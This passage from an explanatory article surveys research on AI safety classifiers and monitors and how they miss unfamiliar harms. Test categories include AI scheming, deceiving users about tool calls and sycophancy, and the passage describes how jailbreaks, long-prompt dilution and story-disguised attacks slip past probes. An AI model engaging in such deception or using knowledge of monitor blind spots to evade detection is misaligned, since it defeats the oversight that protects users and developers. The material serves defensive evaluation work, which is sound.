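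The guard model did much better on prompts like those in the training set. Average recall was 56.6% on the controlling, sycophancy and scheming conversations, which use such prompts, and 12.4% on the other four kinds, where the prompts were also unfamiliar. The two groups also contain different harms, so the prompts may not explain the whole difference.

Feng and colleagues checked whether any of the seven kinds had leaked into the training data by having a language model search a sample of it for each one. The model flagged matches in 0.3% to 2.9% of conversations for six of the kinds and in 7.8% for controlling replies, which also had the highest recall. They attribute most of the matches to mistakes by the model, but controlling replies may be less unfamiliar than the other kinds. Larger guard models did not fix the worst gaps. Across six base models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters,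 recall never exceeded 0.9% for missing tools and was always 0.0% for insecure code.

### Would more kinds in training be enough?

One objection is that production classifiers have trained on far more kinds of harm than MOOD's training set contains, so they might have learned a more general concept of harm. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the held-out kinds to the training data.

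If adding six kinds of harm to the training data raises recall on a seventh, the cause could be that variety teaches the model something general, or that one of the six happens to resemble the seventh. To separate these effects, the researchers compared two arrangements. In the "union", they trained six guard models, each with one extra kind, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. In the "all-but-one" arrangement, they trained a single guard model with all six extra kinds. Both arrangements can benefit from a resemblance between kinds, but only the second can also benefit from training one model on the full variety.

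| Kind tested | No extra kinds | Union of six models | One model, six extra kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Average | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

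Combined variety clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool use. For the other five kinds of harm, the single model did about as well as the union or somewhat worse. The benefit for scheming appeared with all six base models. For hidden tool use, it appeared with all three sizes of Gemma 2 but not with the two larger sizes of Qwen2.5, the other family tested. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on variety alone.

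The comparison slightly understates the benefit of variety, though. Each of the six models in the union has a threshold set to flag 1% of safe conversations, so together they could flag anywhere from 1% to 6%. A single model that matches their recall while flagging only 1% is doing better than the table suggests. A developer would also care about the comparison with the first column, which shows that adding six kinds raised average recall on the seventh by about 20 percentage points.

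Much of that gain came from closely related kinds of harm. A guard model with only hidden tool use added to its training caught 28.4% of the deception about missing tools, the same share as a model trained on the whole union. None of the other six kinds was closely related to insecure code, and training on all six never raised recall on it above about 10% with any base model. One would expect this pattern from Checkervarty's measurements of transfer between kinds.

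The objection is partly right. Training on hundreds of kinds of harm will give a classifier examples similar to most new kinds, and MOOD's 0.6% does not estimate how a commercial system would perform. But a broad training set makes gaps rarer without showing where the remaining ones are, and high recall on familiar harm (90.8% here) does not reveal them. Feng and colleagues also point to failures in deployed systems, such as the sycophancy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but this is weaker evidence because it concerns a chatbot rather than the classifiers that monitor one.

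### Measuring unfamiliarity

If a guard model can't detect a new kind of harm, a second program might at least flag the conversation as unusual. An out-of-distribution detector scores how much a text differs from the training data, whether or not the text looks harmful. Feng and colleagues tried two main types.

The first uses perplexity. They fine-tuned a language model on the safe training conversations only, then measured how well it could predict each token of a new one:

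perplexity = exp(−(1/n) · [log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)])

Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If every token in a 200-token conversation had a probability of 1/4, the perplexity would be 4. If half the tokens had a probability of 1/20 instead, as they might in a reply full of extravagant flattery, it would rise to about 9. But if only ten tokens were surprising, with a probability of 1/400 each, it would rise only to about 5. This is why perplexity helped with sycophancy but not with deception about tools, where the lie is in a few words that have little effect on the average.

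The other detector uses the Mahalanobis distance. Feng and colleagues recorded the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each safe training conversation. They computed the mean μ of these activations and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much they vary in each direction. For a new conversation with activations h,

distance = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ))

In one dimension, this is the number of standard deviations from the mean. A point 5 units from the mean is normal in a direction where safe conversations typically vary by 10, but very unusual in a direction where they vary by 1.

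They then added the scores together:

combined score = guard score + λ · unfamiliarity score

A larger λ gives the detector more influence. They chose the largest value that did not reduce recall on familiar harm, so the unseen kinds of harm did not affect the choice. The table shows the results for Gemma 2 9B, again at a 1% false positive rate on familiar safe conversations. The last column gives the share of harmless conversations flagged after machine translation into Swahili.

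| Method | Published average recall | Average recall on seven unseen kinds | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 31.3% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models, highest score | 37.1% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Guard and perplexity | 43.1% | 36.3% | 10.9% |
| Guard and Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 38.1% | 98.4% |
| Guard and both | 45.7% | 39.2% | 97.8% |

Adding both detectors raised the published average by 7 points and the average for the unseen kinds by 8. More than two-fifths of this gain came from jailbreaks, where recall rose from 46.3% to 70.0%. Recall barely changed in the worst blind spots, where with both detectors it was 0.7% for missing tools, 2.2% for hidden tool use and 0.6% for insecure code. The Mahalanobis detector did slightly better on these three without the perplexity detector, but its highest recall was 8.5%, for hidden tool use.

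The second row shows an ensemble of five guard models, intended to produce varied scores on unfamiliar conversations so that at least one would be high. Their scores were highly correlated, and the ensemble did slightly worse than one model. All five had the same gaps because they were trained on the same examples. Similarly, a second judge adds little to the labels if it shares the first one's mistakes.

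Some researchers question whether a classifier's own activations are the right place to look for unfamiliarity. *Position* argues that detectors built from supervised classifiers answer the wrong question. A network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need to learn what distinguishes an aeroplane from both, and may confidently label it as one of them. Feng and colleagues found signs of this when they plotted the activations of a guard model based on Qwen2.5 32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe, and so did sycophantic and controlling ones, although the model wasn't trained on those kinds. They suggest that the model discards distinctions it didn't need in training. Even so, the guard model's activations worked better than those of the original Gemma model, with a published average of 44.8% against 39.4%. Fine-tuning seems to have preserved or sharpened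 enough information about harm to make up for what it discarded.

Adding the detectors can also take less compute than using a larger guard model. A guard model based on Qwen2.5 1.5B averaged 36.7% with both detectors, while one about 20 times larger averaged 36.0% without them. But the benefit varied, and with Gemma 2 27B, adding both detectors raised the average by only 0.4 points, possibly because Feng and colleagues had not tuned the training settings for that size.

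The gain also shrank at stricter thresholds. With Gemma 2 9B, the two detectors together added 6.1 points at a 2% false positive rate but only 1.8 points at 0.5%. Deployed systems such as Anthropic's refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, a tenth of the stricter rate, and nobody has shown that the detectors would add anything at that level.

### Unfamiliar but harmless

Flagging unusual conversations can cause false alarms, as the Swahili column in the table shows. The guard model alone flagged none of the 500 translated conversations, while the combination with Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4%. The 1% false positive rate applies only to familiar safe conversations. If 1% of harmless traffic were as unfamiliar as the Swahili conversations, the combination would flag nearly all of that 1%, roughly doubling the number of false alarms.

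Feng and colleagues then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector. The share flagged fell to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. Twenty examples can have such a large effect because variance depends on squared distances. Suppose 60,000 safe conversations have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and the Swahili ones lie 100 units away. Adding 20 Swahili conversations raises the variance from 1 to about 4.3, which cuts their measured distance from 100 to about 48.

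This repair is easy for a developer who knows which harmless conversations the detector is flagging. But 7.6% is still well above the intended 1%, and real traffic contains many kinds of unfamiliar harmless conversations, so someone has to notice and check each kind. Widening the range in one direction also makes harmful conversations in that direction look more normal. The benchmark has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it can't be used to measure how much protection the repair loses.

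### Learning only from safe text

Another approach is to train on no harmful examples. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, presents T3, which models ordinary safe prompts and treats anything sufficiently different as a possible threat. Gaps in the harmful text a generator can produce then don't matter, because the training set contains no harmful text.

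T3 converts about 40,000 safe prompts into embeddings with three different models. Around each safe prompt it draws a ball just large enough to contain the prompt's k nearest neighbours in the safe set. Around each new prompt it draws a similar ball, sized by the nearest neighbours among the other new prompts. It then computes four statistics, which Ganguly and colleagues describe as follows:

- **Precision** is 1 if the new prompt lies inside any safe prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.
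- **Density** counts how many safe prompts' balls contain the new prompt, divided by k times the number of safe prompts.
- **Recall** (a different measure from a classifier's recall) is the share of safe prompts that lie inside the new prompt's ball.
- **Coverage** is 1 if at least one safe prompt lies inside the new prompt's ball, and 0 otherwise.

With three embeddings, each prompt gets twelve numbers. A simple statistical model learns which combinations are typical of safe prompts and gives other combinations a high score.

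On OffensEval, a collection of offensive social media posts, one version of T3 flagged 2.0% of safe texts when set to catch 95% of harmful ones. Perspective API, a commercial moderation service, flagged 51.7% of safe texts at the same catch rate. But the safe texts came from collections of instructions for chatbots, so a detector could do well just by distinguishing social media posts from instructions. Ruling this out would require testing on harmless posts from the same source as the offensive ones.

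T3 lost much of its advantage when the safe and harmful texts were more alike. OR-Bench contains harmless prompts that sound harmful, along with toxic ones. After training on 3,500 of the harmless prompts, the better version of T3 flagged 22.2% of the remaining harmless prompts to catch 95% of the toxic ones, while Llama Guard 3, a small guard model from Meta, flagged 14.8%. On HH-RLHF, where Ganguly and colleagues treated the reply people preferred as safe and the rejected one as harmful, every method did about as well as chance. They attribute this to the "safe" replies, many of which contained toxic language, and recommend combining T3 with a model that can reason about borderline cases.

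Results were good on harmful requests reworded as study questions, with an AUROC of 0.98. But the test used only 46 harmful prompts, all produced by one method, and compared them with general instructions rather than real students' questions.

T3's results in other languages call for similar caution. Its AUROC on harmful prompts was nearly the same in 14 languages, but the paper doesn't describe a matching set of harmless prompts in each language. This matters, as MOOD's Swahili results show, because a detector that flagged every German prompt would also catch every harmful one.

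T3's recall and coverage statistics also depend on which other new prompts are in the batch. When a benchmark contains hundreds of similar harmful prompts, they are one another's nearest neighbours, so the ball around each one is small and contains few safe prompts. A lone harmful prompt among ordinary ones would have a larger ball and could look more typical. Using only precision and density, which don't depend on the batch, raised the false positive rate from about 1% or 2% to between 21% and 35% in most of the tests. The published figures may therefore be too optimistic for rare harms, which usually arrive one at a time.

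The approach assumes that harmful text is unusual, but often it isn't. Ganguly and colleagues also applied the plain Mahalanobis distance to embeddings of AdvBench, a set of bluntly worded harmful requests. The AUROC was 0.27, far below chance, so the harmful requests were usually closer to the centre of the safe data than the safe prompts were. In *PROOD*, Tint describes a related problem with prompts that look harmless, and proposes scoring each prompt together with the model's reply. Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier improved with the same change.

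### Generated examples of the unfamiliar

A developer can also use a generator to write unfamiliar text and train a detector on it. Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) did this with Llama 3 70B in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*. They fine-tuned Llama-2 13B to classify text as harmless, harmful, or outside its area, using real examples for the first two classes and generated examples for the third. They then set the threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar texts, and measured how many unfamiliar texts it wrongly accepted.

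One detector was trained on a single category of harmful reply, unethical but non-violent behaviour, and its results depended heavily on how much the unfamiliar text differed from that category. It accepted none of the mathematics or programming problems as familiar, but it accepted 55.8% of the replies about sexual content, drugs and weapons, and 66.4% of those involving discrimination and hate speech. The generated text did help, since several standard detectors that used no outside examples accepted about 90% or more. Training on real examples of the same categories lowered the detector's two rates to 22.0% and 50.6%.

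Nearby outliers also made the original task harder. Without outliers, the model distinguished harmless from harmful replies with 83.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 68.9% when the third class contained generated examples about sexual content, drugs and weapons, probably because these outliers were too similar to the harmful replies.

The main limitation is that someone has to decide what the generator should write. Abbas and colleagues wrote a prompt for each type of unfamiliar text in their tests, which a developer can't do for a harm nobody has thought of. Some transfer is possible, since a detector trained on generated hate speech and mathematics also recognised programming problems perfectly. But programming is about as far from online comments as mathematics is, so this is little evidence that a detector would recognise a new harm that closely resembles a known one.

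The method looks most useful for restricting a model to the area where it works. Starling-RM-7B, an open reward model, picks the better reply in 98% of test pairs about general chat but only 58% of pairs about reasoning. Abbas and colleagues left the reward model unchanged and added a small classifier that takes its final activations as input, trained partly on generated reasoning problems. The classifier identified which area a case belonged to with 94.8% accuracy, compared with 95.2% for one trained on real problems. A developer could use it to discard the reward model's scores for mathematics and code, so that another model isn't trained on scores that are little better than chance.

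## Why tests written by the same generator hide its gaps

Feng and colleagues found the blind spots in their guard model by testing it on kinds of harm they had kept out of training. A developer who generates a few thousand conversations, trains on most of them and tests on the rest is testing on the same kinds of harm the classifier was trained on. If the generator never writes about deception over a failed tool call, the training and test sets both lack examples of it, and the test can't reveal that the classifier misses it.

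In the earlier example of ten equally common kinds of harm, the classifier's recall in use was only 78% because its training data lacked two of them. A test set from the same generator would also lack those two, so measured recall would be 95%, the figure for the other eight. A larger test set would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure, and a second generator wouldn't help if it used the same list of categories.

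Labels can hide errors in the same way. Suppose one model labels both the training set and the test set, it labels warm encouragement of a user's delusion as good support, and such conversations make up 5% of the test. A classifier that copies this mistake but is otherwise perfect scores 100%, while one that makes no mistakes scores 95%, because the test counts its correct flags on these conversations as false alarms. A developer who chose by score would pick the worse classifier. Labelling the test set with a different model helps only partly, since language models share many of their mistakes.

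### Leaving out a whole source

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much a shared source can inflate a score. The study used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, including ordinary questions, plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a prompt or document to hijack the model that reads it. Fomin trained linear probes to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones.

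In the usual test, where every dataset supplies both training and test examples, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. Fomin then tested on each dataset in turn after training only on the others. The AUROC over all these tests was 0.912, which means the probe was about 22 times as likely to rank a harmless prompt above a malicious one. On three other language models, the AUROC fell by 0.080 to 0.165. Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of probes trained on different data, since their scales can differ, but this would also be a problem for a developer who has to fix a threshold in advance.

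The probes may have relied on recognising which dataset a prompt came from. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the same activations with 89% accuracy, and eleven of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so for those the source was enough to predict the label. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes' accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets with a more balanced mix of malicious and harmless prompts. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap.

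Leaving a whole kind of harm out of the training data can lower the results further. Two of the datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, consist of harmful requests. The probe caught 71.1% of these requests when Fomin left the two datasets out one at a time, but only 44.6% when both were left out. For jailbreaks and injections hidden in documents, leaving out the whole kind lowered the results by only about one point more than leaving out single datasets. An unfamiliar dataset can therefore still be too easy a test if the training data includes a similar one.

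### Ten guard models on newly written prompts

Outsiders often can't check whether a guard model has trained on the public prompts they use to test it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) therefore tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The paper's breakdown covers nine of the ten models. The last column here is an estimate from its figures.

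| Guard model | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Gap (points) | Estimated gap, harmful prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 | 9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 3 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 27.8 | 9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 39 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 38.6 | 26 |
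| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 40.6 | 30 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 46 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 61 |

The estimate is necessary because accuracy also counts harmless prompts, and the two sets contain very different shares of them. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, compared with only 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard model that never flagged anything would get 38% of the public prompts right and 7% of the new ones. The last column assumes that each model passed harmless prompts at the same rate in both sets. On that assumption, LlamaGuard-3-8B hardly got worse, catching about a fifth of the harmful prompts in each set. Qwen3Guard-8B fell from catching about 91% of the harmful public prompts to about 30% of the harmful new ones.

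Young suspects some models had trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it. The new prompts were also harder. Young describes the public ones as openly harmful, whereas most of the new ones put the request in a plausible professional setting and used styles Young expected to get past the guard models.

The new prompts' greater difficulty alone doesn't easily explain why the ranking changed. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and LlamaGuard-3-1B caught far fewer of the harmful public prompts than Qwen3Guard-8B, but more of the new ones. But these two models also flagged about a third of harmless prompts, so they may have caught more of the new attacks by flagging more prompts overall. To isolate contamination, someone would have to write new prompts that match the public ones in style and difficulty, and see whether accuracy still drops.

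Whatever the cause, the public scores were a poor guide to performance on the new prompts. A model with a small gap between the two scores can still perform badly. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest gap, 6.5 points, which is within the 8.2-point margin of error for the new prompts, but it got only about half of those prompts right.

### From a perfect score to zero

In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) report an even larger drop. They found that a detector from the security company Protect AI had a perfect F1 score of 1.000 on 50 examples written by a language model, but 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a public set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests that they treated as unseen. They concluded that the detector had memorised public attacks, some of which the generated test probably resembled.

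The zero depends on the threshold. According to the paper, its table lists each detector's best F1 over many thresholds, but this can't be true of the zero. A threshold low enough to flag everything would catch all 100 harmful requests along with the 100 harmless ones, and

F1 = 2 × 100 / (2 × 100 + 100) = 0.667

This detector must have had a fixed threshold. Its AUROC was 0.600, so it ranked harmful requests above harmless ones slightly more often than chance.

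A simpler explanation than memorisation is also possible, based on the detector's scope. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a detector for prompt injections only, and most of JBB-Behaviors consists of direct requests with nothing injected. Fomin also found that the detector caught none of the plain harmful requests in other data. It does much better within its scope, where Protect AI measured 99.93% accuracy on its evaluation set and 95.25% on 20,000 prompts from datasets that weren't used in training. The 50 generated examples covered attacks that the detector could recognise, so its perfect score didn't show that it completely misses plain harmful requests.

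The choice of threshold can greatly inflate a detector's score. Neves and colleagues raised the F1 of their own detector, GuardNet, from 0.77 to 0.92 on the 50 generated examples by moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.65. On JBB-Behaviors, its best F1 at any threshold was 0.714, not far above the 0.667 for flagging everything, and at the threshold that gave this score it flagged 53% of the harmless requests. They warn that developers should set the threshold on separate data.

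### Generated tests from another source

Generated tests are useful, especially for harms with few real examples, as long as their content comes from somewhere other than the training data. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built test questions about self-harm and medical advice in three steps. First, a language model proposed broad topics and subtopics, which experts corrected. A second model, fine-tuned on 2,576 expert-made entries, then added more specific terms. Next, a model with web search looked for published sources on each topic and noted which groups of people they concerned. Finally, a generator wrote questions that combined the topics with these groups.

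The researchers tested three unnamed guard models on self-harm questions from this process, from people, and from a language model with a generic prompt. The table gives the share of questions each guard model judged safe.

| Guard model | Written by people | Generic generated | NodeSyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 29.6% | 35.6% | 73.0% |
| B | 13.7% | 11.3% | 56.4% |
| C | 40.3% | 2.0% | 47.1% |

A developer who tested guard model C only on generic generated questions would see it flag 98% of them and wouldn't learn that it passes 40% of the questions people wrote. Guard model B did well on both sets, and only the NodeSyn questions revealed a possible weakness.

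These figures are not miss rates, though, because reviewers checked that the questions were relevant to self-harm, and a relevant question isn't necessarily harmful. Some NodeSyn questions are written from the point of view of researchers or healthcare professionals, and a guard model may be right to allow a nurse's question about how severe an injury is.

The chatbots' answers are more informative. Rashid and colleagues put the self-harm questions to four chatbots and used a language model to rate the answers. Depending on the chatbot, between 9.9% and 25.5% of the answers to NodeSyn questions were harmful or risky, compared with 1.9% to 15.9% for questions written by people. Without the most specific level of terms, the average across chatbots fell from 16.5% to 13.8%, so the added detail drew out somewhat more of these answers. When given the NodeSyn questions together with the answers,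 the guard models flagged between 0.6% and 4.2% of the pairs. Even if every flag was correct, the best guard model caught only about a quarter of the answers rated harmful or risky.

Some of that disagreement comes from different definitions of risk. The rater could call an answer risky for leaving out sources of help, an omission that guard models don't usually check for. The rater was also a single language model, and people who checked 700 of its ratings found errors in 8.6%. This error rate makes the smaller differences uncertain, but it probably doesn't explain why the guard models flagged so little.

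### Tests that can reveal a gap

A developer can use existing data to hold out one kind of harm at a time, as Checkervarty did. The results suggest how the classifier would handle a kind that nobody has thought of, if that kind is about as similar to the known ones as they are to each other. Each round takes minutes for a linear probe, but a guard model needs another fine-tuning run each time, so its developer may have to hold out only a few kinds that differ most from the rest.

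If recall drops when a different model writes test cases of the same kinds, the classifier has probably learned something about the first model's style. To also look for kinds of cases missing from the training data, the developer needs a new list of situations, ideally written by people who haven't seen the original list, and labels from people or from a model that didn't label the training data.

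Real incidents aren't limited to the harms someone thought to list, but they have to reach the developer by a route that doesn't involve the classifier, such as user complaints. If staff review only the conversations that the classifier flagged, its measured recall will be 100%, however many harmful ones it misses. Public test sets are a doubtful substitute for real incidents. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were over three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the test prompts may still resemble real attacks. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

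Whatever the source of a test, the developer should report recall and sample size for each kind of case, because a single average can hide differences between them. In *aiXamine* (2026), which evaluates chatbots rather than classifiers, Grok 3 scored above 90 in two safety categories and below 70 in three others on the same test.

### How much a test without misses can establish

Suppose a classifier catches all n harmful cases in a test. If its true miss rate is p and the cases are independent, the probability of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

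(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is close to −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. The table gives exact values.

| Cases, none missed | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 145 | 2.0% |
| 520 | 0.57% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% |

Even a classifier that misses none of 145 real cases could still have a true miss rate as high as about 2%. A single miss would raise that upper limit to 3.2%.

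The limit applies only to the kinds of harm in the test. Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that they can also apply it to subgroups of patients, such as an age group. If 145 cases are spread evenly over ten kinds of harm, each kind has 14 or 15 cases, and its limit is 18% or 19%. The limit for a kind with no cases is 100%.

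Similar cases also count for less than independent ones. If a test contains m variations on each situation, and the results within a situation have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of cases is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Kaur gives the example of test cases in groups of 25 variations with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, which divides the effective number of cases by 3.4. A test with 520 such cases is then equivalent to about 153 independent ones, and the upper limit on the error rate after a perfect score is about 2% instead of 0.57%. Generated tests are especially prone to this problem because generators tend to repeat a few plots.

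A developer needs about 300 independent cases without a miss to bring the upper limit on the miss rate for one kind of harm down to 1%. Finding that many real cases of a rare harm could mean reading millions of messages. Generating 300 cases takes far less work, but the limit would then apply only to the generator's cases. As Kaur points out, finding no misses on cases from one source puts no limit on failures in another unless there is some reason to think the two are alike.

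## Closing gaps with real cases and adversarial search

Once a developer finds that a classifier misses some kind of harm, they need examples of it. They can look for these in real traffic or reward a generator for text the classifier gets wrong.

### Choosing which messages to label

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an early OpenAI moderation classifier built with both generated and real examples. It scored text for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment. Labelling prompts at random would have found few harmful examples, since only 0.04% of sampled prompts involved self-harm. For categories without a suitable public dataset, the team started with text from the language model GPT-3, which they prompted using a template with randomly chosen details, such as the narrator, the type of text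 and the writing level. They used this text to train both a first classifier and the people who would label real messages.

They then added real examples in repeated rounds:

1. They drew a large random sample of traffic, masked personal information and scored each message with the latest classifier.
2. They picked some messages at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.
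3. They combined these and sampled again, weighting each group of messages with similar metadata by the square root of its size. A group 100 times larger than another therefore got only 10 times the weight.
4. People labelled the selected messages, and the team retrained the classifier.

To test this procedure, Markov and colleagues started with 6,000 labelled public examples and ran three rounds, scoring 500,000 real messages and labelling about 2,000 in each. They then repeated the experiment with purely random selection. About 40% of the messages chosen by their procedure had at least one harmful label, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. For hate that included threats or calls for violence, the shares were 0.67% and 0.03%, or about 40 examples in 6,000 compared with two. The procedure also improved the classifier more than random selection did in every category.

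A separate experiment compared training sets. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which average the share of flags that are correct over all levels of recall. A perfect score is 1.

| Category | 90,000 public examples | With 69,000 synthetic examples | With 60,000 real messages too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.417 | 0.551 | 0.843 |
| Threatening hate | 0.393 | 0.570 | 0.851 |
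| Self-harm | 0.063 | 0.086 | 0.621 |
| Graphic violence | 0.165 | 0.093 | 0.443 |

The synthetic examples were mainly meant to stop the classifier from treating any mention of a demographic group as hate. Templates paired the same negative description with a group of people in some examples and an object in others. Unsurprisingly, given this design, the synthetic examples helped with hate but did little for self-harm. The researchers did not report results for a classifier trained on the public and real examples alone, so it is unclear whether the synthetic ones still helped once real messages were available.

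Adding generated text in bulk made the classifier worse. The team generated two examples for every labelled one they had and labelled them according to the prompts. They suspect that wrong labels outweighed any benefit. Smaller batches did help with rare subcategories when the prompts contained real examples and people labelled the output.

Unlabelled traffic helped before any real messages had been labelled. Markov and colleagues added a term to the loss that discouraged the classifier from learning features that differed between public examples and real traffic, which is a way to reduce the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. With only public labels, the added term raised the self-harm score from 0.063 to 0.281. With 60,000 labelled real messages, it raised that score only from 0.621 to 0.632, and the hate score fell slightly.

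The selection procedure relies on the current classifier's scores, so it is good at finding more examples of harms the classifier partly recognises but bad at finding blind spots. If the classifier scores a kind of harm near zero, those messages are neither above the threshold nor near 0.5, and only the random part of the sample can include them. If 700 of the 2,000 messages in a round are random, and the missed kind makes up one message in 100,000, the chance that the round includes even one is about 0.7%.

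### What a few real examples add

A classifier trained on generated text may need only a few real examples to improve. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on about 8,000 messages written by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's first examples relied too heavily on telltale words, so the researchers had it write pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then messages for each situation in various tones, lengths, languages and styles. They also removed examples that a simple word-counting classifier could label too easily.

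A probe on Llama-3.3-70B reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six outside datasets, five of which contained human-written text, without training on any examples from them. But at a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model used as a classifier.

The researchers then continued training the probes on a small number of samples from the four datasets that had examples set aside for development. As few as 32 samples, half of them high-stakes, improved performance significantly, and with more samples the probes outperformed a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained first on synthetic data also beat probes trained only on the new samples. This advantage shrank as the number of new samples grew, but it was still present at 256. The synthetic data gave the probes a good starting point, and the new samples adapted them to the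 target data. Similarly, a few real trials improved the robot simulations, and 20 Swahili conversations reduced false alarms in MOOD.

Sixteen high-stakes examples are easy to find in a balanced dataset. But if a harm appears in 0.01% of messages, finding 16 cases by random sampling requires labelling about 160,000 messages. A selection procedure that makes harmful cases 20 times as common in the sample reduces this to about 8,000.

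This is also a favourable case for synthetic data, because high-stakes was the concept that transferred best between kinds in Checkervarty's experiments. GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, and the researchers removed cases it found ambiguous. The AUROC therefore partly measures agreement with GPT-4o on clear cases, though people who checked a subset mostly agreed with its labels. The average also hides the probes' poor results on posts about mental health, where they did worse than almost every other method. McKenzie and colleagues don't know why.

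### Changing the probe instead of the data

A developer can sometimes close a gap by changing the classifier's design instead of adding examples. Adding long prompts to the Gemini attention probe's training largely fixed its failure on long attacks, but made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the chips' memory. Kramár and colleagues therefore looked for designs that could be trained on short prompts and still work on long ones.

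An attention probe's score is a weighted average over tokens, so a long prompt can dilute an attack. Suppose an attack has 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token scores −1, and the probe gives attack tokens 1,000 times the weight of the others. With 900 other tokens, the average is about 4.95. With 900,000, it is

(100 × 1,000 × 5 − 900,000) / (100 × 1,000 + 900,000) = −0.4

so the prompt looks harmless. One remedy, called MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring token instead of the average. Another takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens. The table compares these with a prompted language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

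| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe, short training prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, long prompts added | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Highest-scoring token | 0.4% | 7.8% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
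| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Scoring each prompt by its highest-scoring token caught nearly every long attack but flagged many harmless prompts, because any one of a million tokens can produce a stray high score. The ten-token average worked nearly as well as training on long prompts and used a fraction of the resources. An automated search through about 2,500 designs also arrived at versions of MultiMax.

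The researchers made the long test prompts by adding large amounts of code to short requests, so the harmful part was always in one place. A design that looks for a few suspicious tokens may work less well when the harm is spread across a long conversation.

The last two columns show problems that the new designs did not solve. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, so adding more might help, but the paper doesn't test this. The disguised attacks were harmful requests that a language model had rewritten as stories. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the classifier.

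### Rewarding a generator for the classifier's mistakes

In adversarial generation, a generator learns to write examples that the current classifier gets wrong, and the classifier then trains on them. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this method at Apple with a small 300-million-parameter classifier and a 7-billion-parameter generator that hadn't been trained to refuse.

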